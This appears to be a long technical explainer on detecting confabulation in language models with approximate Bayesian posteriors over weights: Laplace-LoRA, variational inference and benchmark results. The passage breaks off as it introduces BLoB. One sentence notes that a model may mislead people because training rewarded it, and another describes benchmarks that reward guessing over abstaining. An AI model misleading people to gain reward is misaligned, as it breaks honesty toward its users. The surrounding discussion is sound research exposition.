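# Can approximate Bayesian uncertainty in network weights detect confabulation in language models?

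## What is confabulation, and what is uncertainty about weights?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers questions in fluent sentences that look much the same whether the answer is true or made up. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations. Confabulations are hallucinations that are also arbitrary, so asking the same question again may well produce a different answer.

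Some proposed methods for detecting confabulations come from Bayesian statistics. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, while a Bayesian method keeps a range of settings that all fit the training data and compares their answers. Nobody can do this exactly for a network that large, so the working methods are approximations. It is an open question whether they are good enough to separate what a model has learned from what it makes up.

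### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, reckon about 1,300 tokens to 1,000 English words. At each step the network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The Bank of Canada is expected to". A model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, and then the random seed, the number that starts the random draw, decides which word appears. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a prompt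 $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ everything before it.

This procedure does not involve looking up facts. The model produces an invented citation by the same computation as a real one, and just as fluently, as Sharpton and colleagues stress. Many assistants now add a web search, which helps, but a model can still misread the page it finds.

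It might seem that cleaner training text would cure the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that it would not. Their argument turns a language model into a classifier. Take a pile of candidate statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and call a statement valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a certain threshold. This classifier will make some mistakes, and its misclassification rate bounds the rate at which the model generates errors:

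$$\text{error rate}\;\geq\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. This miscalibration tends to be small after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token. For birthdays, the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is also small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. When both terms are small, the model must make up answers where the classifier must make errors.

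The classifier fails on facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, which cannot be worked out from anything else. A model learns spelling and grammar well because they recur throughout the training text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues (2026) show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times.

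Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

### Confabulation and other wrong answers

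In the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

That is a confabulation as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues define it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the *Nature* paper that popularized the term in this field. They use it for fluent claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, where arbitrary means that the answer is "sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed". In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A confabulating model can therefore sometimes be right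 by luck. A 2024 blog post of the same title by their group, OATML, suggests testing for confabulation by asking the same question again with a different seed and checking whether the answer changes.

Hallucination is a much broader term, covering any fluent output that is false or that the given source does not support. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, divide it into failures of factuality, where the output contradicts the world or invents things that do not exist, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the instructions, the supplied text or its own reasoning. Neither category depends on whether the error would recur, so an invented court case that a model cites every time is a failure of factuality but not a confabulation.

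Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from several other kinds of error. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training text, mislead people because training rewarded it for doing so, or reason wrongly in a systematic way. A single answer containing one of these errors can look like confabulation, but resampling produces the same falsehood. Detectors that rely on variation between samples therefore rate such errors as low in uncertainty by design. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) makes this point about mistakes that the model copies from its data.

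Answers can vary with the seed for reasons other than missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues (2025) also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and the right answer is 1. This counts as confabulation under the definition above because the answer changes with the seed, but the cause is the model's systematic weakness with letters, not a fact missing from the training data. Some papers define confabulation by its cause instead of its symptom. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, defines it as answering without enough knowledge to support the answer. The two definitions usually cover the same cases, but the letter count shows that they can differ. A method that measures missing knowledge may therefore not detect every answer that varies.

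The "irrelevant details" include the seed for sampling and the random choices made in training, such as the order in which the network sees its data. A user can hide the seed's effect by always taking the most probable token, which makes the answer repeatable but no better founded. If a different data order would have produced a model that gives a different birthday for the same person, then the birthday is arbitrary, even if the finished model always gives the same one. Resampling one model cannot reveal this, but comparing several weight settings might show it.

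### The posterior over weights

Write $\theta$ for the complete list of weights and $D$ for the training data, made up of examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over weights, a probability distribution over settings in the light of the data:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i\mid\theta)$$

The first factor, $p(\theta)$, is the prior, which measures how plausible the setting was before any data. Each other factor is a likelihood, the probability that the setting assigns to one training example.

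A small calculation shows why this might bear on invented answers. Suppose two settings of the weights start out equally plausible and differ only in how they complete "The capital of France is". Setting A gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and setting B gives it 0.3. Each time the sentence occurs in the training data with "Paris", the ratio of A's plausibility to B's triples. After ten occurrences, A is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as plausible as B, so B is effectively ruled out. Now suppose the settings differ only on the birthday of someone the training data never mentions. Every training example has the same likelihood under both settings, so they remain equally plausible in the posterior. If the birthday occurs once, the data favour one setting, but only by a small factor.

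In general, a wide posterior is a sign of too little data, and under suitable conditions it narrows around the best-fitting setting as data accumulate, as Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, explain. Ordinary training returns one point and discards the width. The Bayesian prediction for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over the whole posterior, which in practice means an average over $K$ sampled settings:

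$$p(y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y\mid x,\theta_k)$$

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) identifies heavy computation as the standing drawback of Bayesian neural networks. Simeone and Romano also caution that disagreement among sampled weight settings measures missing knowledge only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified. Researchers often choose priors for mathematical tractability, and a poor prior could make the settings agree where the data provide no information, or disagree where the data are clear.

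### Total uncertainty and disagreement

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For answers $y$ with probabilities $p(y)$, it is $H=-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, measured in nats. The Bank of Canada example above has an entropy of about 0.90 nats. If one of the three words had a probability of 0.9 and the other two shared the rest equally, the entropy would fall to about 0.4 nats.

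With a posterior over weights there are two entropies to compute. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Expected entropy comes from taking the entropy of each setting separately and averaging afterwards. The difference between them is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, and it measures how far the settings disagree:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x,D)}_{\text{mutual information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta\mid D)}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

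*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses this difference to choose which data point to label next. The method selects inputs for which the averaged prediction is uncertain but each parameter setting gives a confident one, because labeling those inputs rules out the most settings.

The simplest case has two equally plausible weight settings and two candidate answers. In the table, 99/1 means a probability of 0.99 for the first answer and 0.01 for the second.

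| Setting A | Setting B | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 80/20 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.024 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average and the same predictive entropy, $\ln 2$ or 0.693 nats. In the first row, both settings give equal probability to both answers, so knowing which setting is correct would not help to predict the answer. In the second row, each setting gives a different answer a probability close to 1, so almost all the uncertainty is about which setting is correct. In the third row, both settings favor the same answer but with different probabilities, so the mutual information is small.

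Statisticians treat mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more data. They treat expected entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even with full knowledge, for example because a question has several good answers. These labels are less accurate when the posterior is a poor fit.

The table also shows the limits of resampling a single model. Someone who samples only from setting A in the second row will see the same answer 99 times in 100 and conclude that the model's uncertainty is low. In the first row, the same person will see plenty of variation but can't tell from the samples whether the model lacks a fact or the question has two good answers. Farquhar and colleagues draw all their samples from one model and say that they do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

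Real answers are whole sentences, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways, a problem the two-answer case leaves out. A usable score must therefore first group answers that mean the same thing, as semantic entropy does.

### LoRA adapters

A posterior over every weight of a large model is out of reach for most researchers, and many of them put it on a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further on a particular task. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen. Training adjusts only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the network adds to it:

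$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. One frozen base model can be used with many adapters, each giving a different weight setting, although all of them share the same pretrained $W$.

### Measures of a good detector

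A detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, and researchers compare the scores with whether each answer is right. Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and its two wrong ones score 0.4 and 0.9.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. This example has six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, and in the sixth it scores 0.4 while the right answer scores 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

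Accuracy at fixed coverage measures how accurate a system is when it answers a fixed share of questions and declines the rest. Three of the five answers are right, an accuracy of 60%. Declining the most uncertain one leaves four, a coverage of 80%, and three of those are right, so accuracy rises to 75%. At 40% coverage, both remaining answers are right. Farquhar and colleagues call this measure rejection accuracy. It depends heavily on the model's original accuracy, so it is better suited to comparing detectors on one model than to comparisons across models.

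Calibration error, usually reported as expected calibration error (ECE), measures how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.05=0.11$.

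A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence doesn't help detect wrong answers. If it attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Conversely, halving every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged but can make the ECE much worse. Improvements in calibration, which Bayesian methods often aim for, are therefore weak evidence that a method has become better at detecting wrong answers.

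All these measures normally use correctness as the label, but not every wrong answer is a confabulation. A misconception that the model repeats every time also counts as wrong, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they argue that scoring against correctness inherently tests epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on how well their method finds confabulations, because the wrong answers include consistent errors that it was never meant to catch.

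### The hypothesis

Weight-space methods compare the outputs of several plausible weight settings. The case for them rests on the hypothesis that these settings agree on what the model knows, meaning answers that the training data were enough to determine, and disagree on what it invents. The reasoning comes from Kang and colleagues, who link epistemic uncertainty to fabrication because a model forced to answer outside its knowledge is more likely to make something up.

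A rough illustration comes from Kalai and colleagues (2026), who asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer: ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The assistants are separate products with different designs and training data, so they are not samples from one posterior, but the hypothesis predicts the same kind of disagreement between different weight settings of a single network.

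The prediction depends on each setting of the weights strongly favoring its own answer. Suppose instead that every setting spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible birthdays. Each distribution has an entropy of $\ln 365$, about 5.9 nats, and so does the average of these distributions. The mutual information is therefore zero, even though the model has no information about the date and any answer it samples is almost certain to be a confabulation. Predictive entropy would still flag the question, but resampling one model would flag it too.

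## How does the Laplace approximation work on a language model?

Comparing plausible weight settings requires a posterior distribution to draw them from. The Laplace approximation builds one around a trained network without changing the training procedure. The mathematics dates from the 18th century, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. Many researchers later passed it over, probably because they thought it was computationally demanding, hard to program or too old. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the less demanding variants, released a software library for them and found the method competitive with more popular ones while using less computation.

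### From trained weights to a Gaussian

Training searches for the weights that minimize a loss. In Bayesian terms, the usual loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\log p(z_n\mid\theta)-\log p(\theta)$$

The first part of the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ penalizes the network for giving the training examples a low probability. The second corresponds to the prior. For example, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, so the weights with the lowest loss are also the most probable. They are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, written $\hat\theta$ here.

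The next step replaces the loss near $\hat\theta$ with a quadratic bowl. A second-order Taylor expansion has a constant, a linear and a quadratic term, and the linear one vanishes because the slope at a minimum is zero:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Putting the quadratic into $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ gives the formula of a Gaussian, apart from a constant factor. Its mean and covariance can be read off directly:

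$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\;H^{-1}\big),\qquad H=-\sum_n\nabla^2\log p(z_n\mid\hat\theta)+\lambda I$$

Here $\lambda$ is the prior's precision, the inverse of its variance. The posterior is narrow where the loss curves sharply, because a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse, and wide where the loss is flat, because the data hardly constrain the weights.

The Gaussian covers only weights near one solution. It assigns almost no probability to a distant setting of the weights that fits the data equally well but gives a different birthday for the same person. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the approximation is accurate near the trained weights but can be poor in regions of high curvature.

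### A case with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and predicts success with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The weight is then a logit, a raw score that this formula turns into a probability. With a flat prior and $k$ successes in $n$ trials, the log posterior is $k\ln p+(n-k)\ln(1-p)$ plus a constant. Its slope, $k-np$, is zero at $p=k/n$. Its second derivative is $-np(1-p)$, so the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of

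$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

For 9 successes in 10 trials, the best logit is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, which is all that ordinary training would return. The Laplace approximation adds a standard deviation of 1.05, and one standard deviation either side covers probabilities from about 0.76 to 0.96. For 900 successes in 1,000, the best logit is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.105 and the range shrinks to 0.89–0.91.

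If all ten trials succeed, however, the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows. With a flat prior, the posterior has no peak to expand around, so a proper prior is needed to create one. A similar problem arises when a fine-tuned network assigns its training answers probabilities close to 1. The factor $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero, so the examples contribute little curvature and the width of the posterior depends heavily on $\lambda$.

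### Curvature for billions of weights

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 7 billion rows and columns, or $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take about 100 exabytes, and the method also requires inverting the matrix. Restricting the posterior to LoRA adapters makes the Hessian much smaller, but it is still too large to use in full. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, count roughly 6 million adapter weights on a 7-billion-weight model, which gives a Hessian with 36 trillion entries.

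Size is not the only difficulty. A network's exact Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and its inverse is then not a valid covariance. Researchers therefore usually substitute the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives:

$$F=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x_n,\hat\theta)^\top\Big]$$

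The expectation is over answers drawn from the model's own predictions, not over the training labels. Each term is a vector multiplied by its own transpose, so the sum can't have negative curvature. In the one-weight case, the gradient is $y-p$, where $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Its expected square is $p(1-p)$, and ten trials add up to 0.9, the same curvature as before. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix takes the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and uses first derivatives to convert it to curvature with respect to the weights. For the usual classification loss, the two matrices are identical.

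The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so it has to be simplified. The most drastic simplification keeps only the diagonal, which treats every weight as independent of the others. This cuts memory from quadratic to linear in the number of weights (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024, *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*).

Kronecker factors keep more of the correlations. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is the product $g_i a_j$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ the gradient at its output. The layer's Fisher block can therefore be approximated with two much smaller matrices:

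$$F_\ell\approx N\;\overline{aa^\top}\otimes\overline{gg^\top}$$

The bars denote averages over the data, and the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. The approximation assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently and ignores correlations between layers.

Take one adapter matrix with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, or 32,768 weights:

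| Form | What it stores | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 32,768 by 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Kronecker factors | 8 by 8 and 4,096 by 4,096 | 16,777,280 |
| Kronecker factors, the large one at rank 10 | 8 by 8 and 4,096 by 10 | 41,024 |
| Diagonal | one variance per weight | 32,768 |

The larger Kronecker factor alone has as many entries as the frozen 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix that the adapter modifies. Storing it in full would cancel LoRA's memory savings, so Yang and colleagues compress it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) avoids the large factor by placing the posterior on a small square matrix between two fixed projections. At rank 8, a diagonal version of this posterior needs 64 variances per layer.

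### From weights to predictions

The obvious way to use the Gaussian is to draw weight settings from it, run the network with each and average the predictions. This can work badly. One explanation, which Daxberger and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices describe the curvature of a linearized network, while the sampled weights go into the original one. The usual remedy is to linearize the prediction as well:

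$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\hat\theta}(x)+J(x)(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The vector $f$ contains the logits, one for each possible answer, and $J(x)$ contains their first derivatives with respect to the weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so the logits are Gaussian with mean $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and covariance $\Lambda=J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance. For a question with four options, $\Lambda$ is a 4-by-4 matrix. The software draws sets of logits from this distribution, converts each set into probabilities and averages them, so it runs the network with only one setting of the weights.

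In the one-weight example, averaging over the Gaussian for 9 successes in 10 gives a probability of about 0.86 instead of 0.90. For 900 in 1,000 it stays at 0.90. A two-answer question with logit $m$ and variance $v$ has a convenient approximation:

$$\bar p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}$$

The variance moves the probability towards one half but never past it, so the more probable answer stays the same. Linearized Laplace can therefore make a model less confident without making it more accurate.

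All of this depends on the prior precision $\lambda$. One option is to tune it on held-out questions. Another is to maximize the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation provides an estimate of it:

$$p(D)\approx e^{-\mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)}\,(2\pi)^{P/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights. This needs no held-out data, an advantage when there are only a few hundred training examples. Both options require a fine-tuned model first. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, instead estimate the prior before fine-tuning. They reason that a single unknown adapter would shift the model's outputs on all the training questions together, so the pretrained model's errors should be correlated across similar questions. The strength of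 that correlation gives the prior's width in closed form. On RoBERTa-large, an older text-classification model, their estimate led to better calibration than the evidence did.

### Laplace-LoRA

Before 2023, the only use of the method on a language model that Yang and colleagues knew of covered the last layer of DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights. Their Laplace-LoRA applied it to all the adapter weights of Llama-2-7B, about a hundred times larger. They chose fine-tuning because it often relies on small datasets and leaves models overconfident, whereas large pretrained models already seemed reasonably well calibrated. The procedure has four steps:

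1. Fine-tune the adapters in the ordinary way. The result is $\hat\theta$.
2. Pass the training data through the model and collect the two Kronecker factors for each adapter matrix, treating $A$ and $B$ as separate linear layers.
3. Choose $\lambda$ by gradient ascent on the evidence.
4. For each test question, compute the derivatives of the answer logits, form $\Lambda$, sample logits and average the resulting probabilities.

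In step 2, the program compresses the 4,096-by-4,096 factor without ever building it in full. It keeps a thin matrix with, say, 10 columns, appends each new activation or gradient vector as an extra column, and uses a singular value decomposition to cut the result back to the 10 most important directions. Standard matrix identities then reduce step 4 to inverting a matrix whose side is the adapter rank times the compression rank, which is 80 by 80 for ranks 8 and 10. In the paper's tests, memory use rose by about 1–5% and running time by about 10%. The running time includes collecting the factors ten times, though once would be enough in practice.

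The tests used six sets of common-sense and reading questions, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence. ARC and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ contains true-or-false questions about a passage. The table gives results after 5,000 training steps, in percent. The ensemble averages three separately trained adapters.

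| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Laplace | ECE, ordinary | ECE, ensemble | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 67.4 | 67.3 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.3 | 65.3 | 31.0 | 21.9 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 | 85.1 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 5.4 |
| Winogrande-medium | 73.4 | 73.4 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 7.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.7 | 78.9 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 86.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

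On Winogrande-small, the ordinary model was right two thirds of the time but assigned its answers an average probability of nearly 99%. Laplace-LoRA removed almost all of that gap without changing accuracy.

The results depended heavily on the details of the approximation. Replacing the Kronecker factors with a diagonal form raised the error on BoolQ from 4.0% to 17.0%, and results on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA were also worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Restricting the posterior to the output layer helped little on three of the six datasets when the prior was chosen using the evidence. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the earlier layers, which produced almost all the variance in the logits.

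Felicioni and colleagues had more success with the last layer in a different task. Their GPT-2 models learned to decide whether to publish online comments, and saw only the consequences of the action they took. Drawing weights from a last-layer Laplace posterior before each decision gave better results on all four datasets than always taking the action with the highest predicted reward. It also did better than the diagonal form. The last layer was new and randomly initialized, so there was a lot of uncertainty about its weights.

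Laplace-LoRA was less reliable on a second model, Mistral-7B. It reduced calibration error from 22.0% to 8.2% on Winogrande-small, but raised it from 16.1% to 21.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5% to 21.6% on ARC-Easy. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was 89.4%, so overconfidence can account for at most 10.6 points of the 21.6% error. At least half of that error must therefore be underconfidence, which means the posterior was too wide.

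### Comparison with a single constant

Temperature scaling is a much simpler way to correct overconfidence. It divides all of a model's logits by one constant, chosen on held-out questions. Yang and colleagues compared it with Laplace-LoRA, setting aside a fifth of the training data to tune both. Laplace-LoRA had the lower calibration error on five of the six datasets, for example 7.8% against 12.8% on Winogrande-small. The exception was ARC-Challenge, where temperature scaling had an error of 4.6% and Laplace-LoRA 7.5%.

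The formula for two-answer questions explains why the results are close. If the variance $v$ were the same for every question, Laplace would also divide every logit by one constant, and the two methods would be equivalent. Neither would change which answers rank as most uncertain, so the AUROC would stay the same however much the calibration improved. Any extra ability to find errors must come from differences in $v$ between questions, and Yang and colleagues did not report a measure that isolates their effect.

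Their tests on unfamiliar subjects come closer. They fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA and then asked it questions from other fields, where a good posterior should make it less confident. With the prior chosen using the model evidence, the calibration error fell from 34.2% to 17.9% on health questions and from 35.2% to 24.7% on law. But the model answered only 37% of the law questions correctly and remained far too confident. When they tuned both methods on held-out data, temperature scaling did about as well as the Laplace approximation on these two subjects. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which introduces a competing method that learns the posterior during training, also concludes that corrections made after training still work when the test questions differ only slightly from the training data.

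### Extension to mixture-of-experts models

Many newer language models use a mixture of experts, in which layers contain small subnetworks, the experts, and a gate selects a few of them for each token. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh et al., 2025) puts the Laplace posterior on the second linear layer of each expert instead of on added adapters. Both Kronecker factors are then large, with sides of 11,008 and 4,096 in the paper's example, so the method compresses both. At rank 10, the main calculation needs only a 100-by-100 matrix for each expert.

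The paper reports that calibration error on DeepSeekMoE-16B falls from 32.6% to 2.5% on Winogrande-small and from 16.4% to 5.9% on OpenBookQA. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, its table gives an error of 11.5% for the new method and 10.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, although the text claims that the new method has the lowest error on every benchmark.

The numbers have more serious problems. For the other model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the ordinary fine-tuning results match those that Yang and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B to the last digit, in all 15 values on the five datasets that the papers share, which two different models would not produce. Laplace-LoRA's errors of 2.1% on Winogrande-small and 7.4% on ARC-Challenge appear as 5.2% and 9.4%, which makes the new method's 3.1% on Winogrande-small look better than Laplace-LoRA's result when it is worse. The DeepSeekMoE accuracies on ARC-Challenge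 are also about 0.75 times the Qwen ones for all six methods. The construction is sound in principle, but these results are not reliable evidence of how well it works.

### Multiple-choice calibration and invented facts

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) say the Laplace-LoRA experiments became the standard test for later Bayesian adapters. They built their benchmark, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, partly to replace those experiments. Their main objection is that models now gain little from fine-tuning on most of these datasets. A recent Qwen3 model scored 91.2% on ARC-Challenge before fine-tuning and 91.8% after. In such cases the Bayesian method mostly corrects the model's confidence, and temperature scaling is often competitive at this, while the Bayesian method takes more computation. Fine-tuning helped more on Winogrande, raising the score from 51.1% to 76.0%, but the methods' results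 converged there as the training set grew.

These tests also give the model no chance to invent a birthday or a court case, as it might when confabulating. The right answer is always among the options, and the score depends on the probabilities of a few tokens such as A, B, C and D, so the model can err only by choosing the wrong letter. A posterior over adapters also leaves out uncertainty in the frozen weights, which hold most of the model's factual knowledge.

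Uncertainty is also harder to compute for free text. Linearized prediction needs a separate gradient for each possible output, so a four-option question needs four. In a written answer, the model chooses each token from tens of thousands, so applying the method directly would need tens of thousands of gradients per token. A practical system would have to consider only the most likely tokens or go back to sampling weights. Dialameh and colleagues leave open-ended generation to future work.

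## How do variational methods and ensembles approximate the posterior?

The Laplace approximation measures curvature at the point where ordinary training stopped. Variational methods learn the width of the posterior during training, so the width can also influence the weights that training settles on. Ensembles train several networks and use the spread of their answers to measure uncertainty, without a formula for the distribution.

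### Variational inference

Variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions $q(\theta)$, usually Gaussians, for the member closest to the true posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta\mid D)$ over weights drawn from $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because the posterior contains the unknown constant $p(D)$. Bayes' rule gets around the problem:

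$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound must shrink the last term, the distance to the true posterior. The bound is the expected fit to the data minus a penalty for moving away from the prior.

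To optimize it by gradient descent, the software writes each random weight as $\theta=m+s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and treats the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ as ordinary parameters. At each step it draws noise, runs the network with the resulting weights and uses the gradient to update $m$ and $s$.

A single weight shows how the two parts settle on a width. Suppose the loss has curvature $h$ around its minimum and the prior has a variance of 1. Noise of size $s$ raises the expected loss by $\tfrac12hs^2$, and the penalty contributes $\tfrac12s^2-\ln s$. The sum is smallest at

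$$s^2=\frac{1}{h+1}$$

The standard deviation is 0.1 when the curvature is 99 and 1 when the curvature is zero, so a weight that the data do not constrain keeps its prior width. The Laplace approximation gives the same standard deviations here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, the methods differ because variational inference averages the loss over the whole region that $q$ covers.

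Most versions for language models also assume that the weights vary independently, which makes $q$ too narrow when they are correlated. Take two weights whose posterior has the precision matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The true variance of each weight is $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3, but the best Gaussian with independent weights gives each a variance of 1. A single Gaussian also tends to settle around one solution, because the divergence heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none. Variational inference can therefore miss distant solutions, as the Laplace approximation does.

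### BLoB: one random matrix

Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation (*BLoB*; Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) models each entry of the adapter matrix $A$ as an independent Gaussian and leaves $B$ as ordinary numbers.

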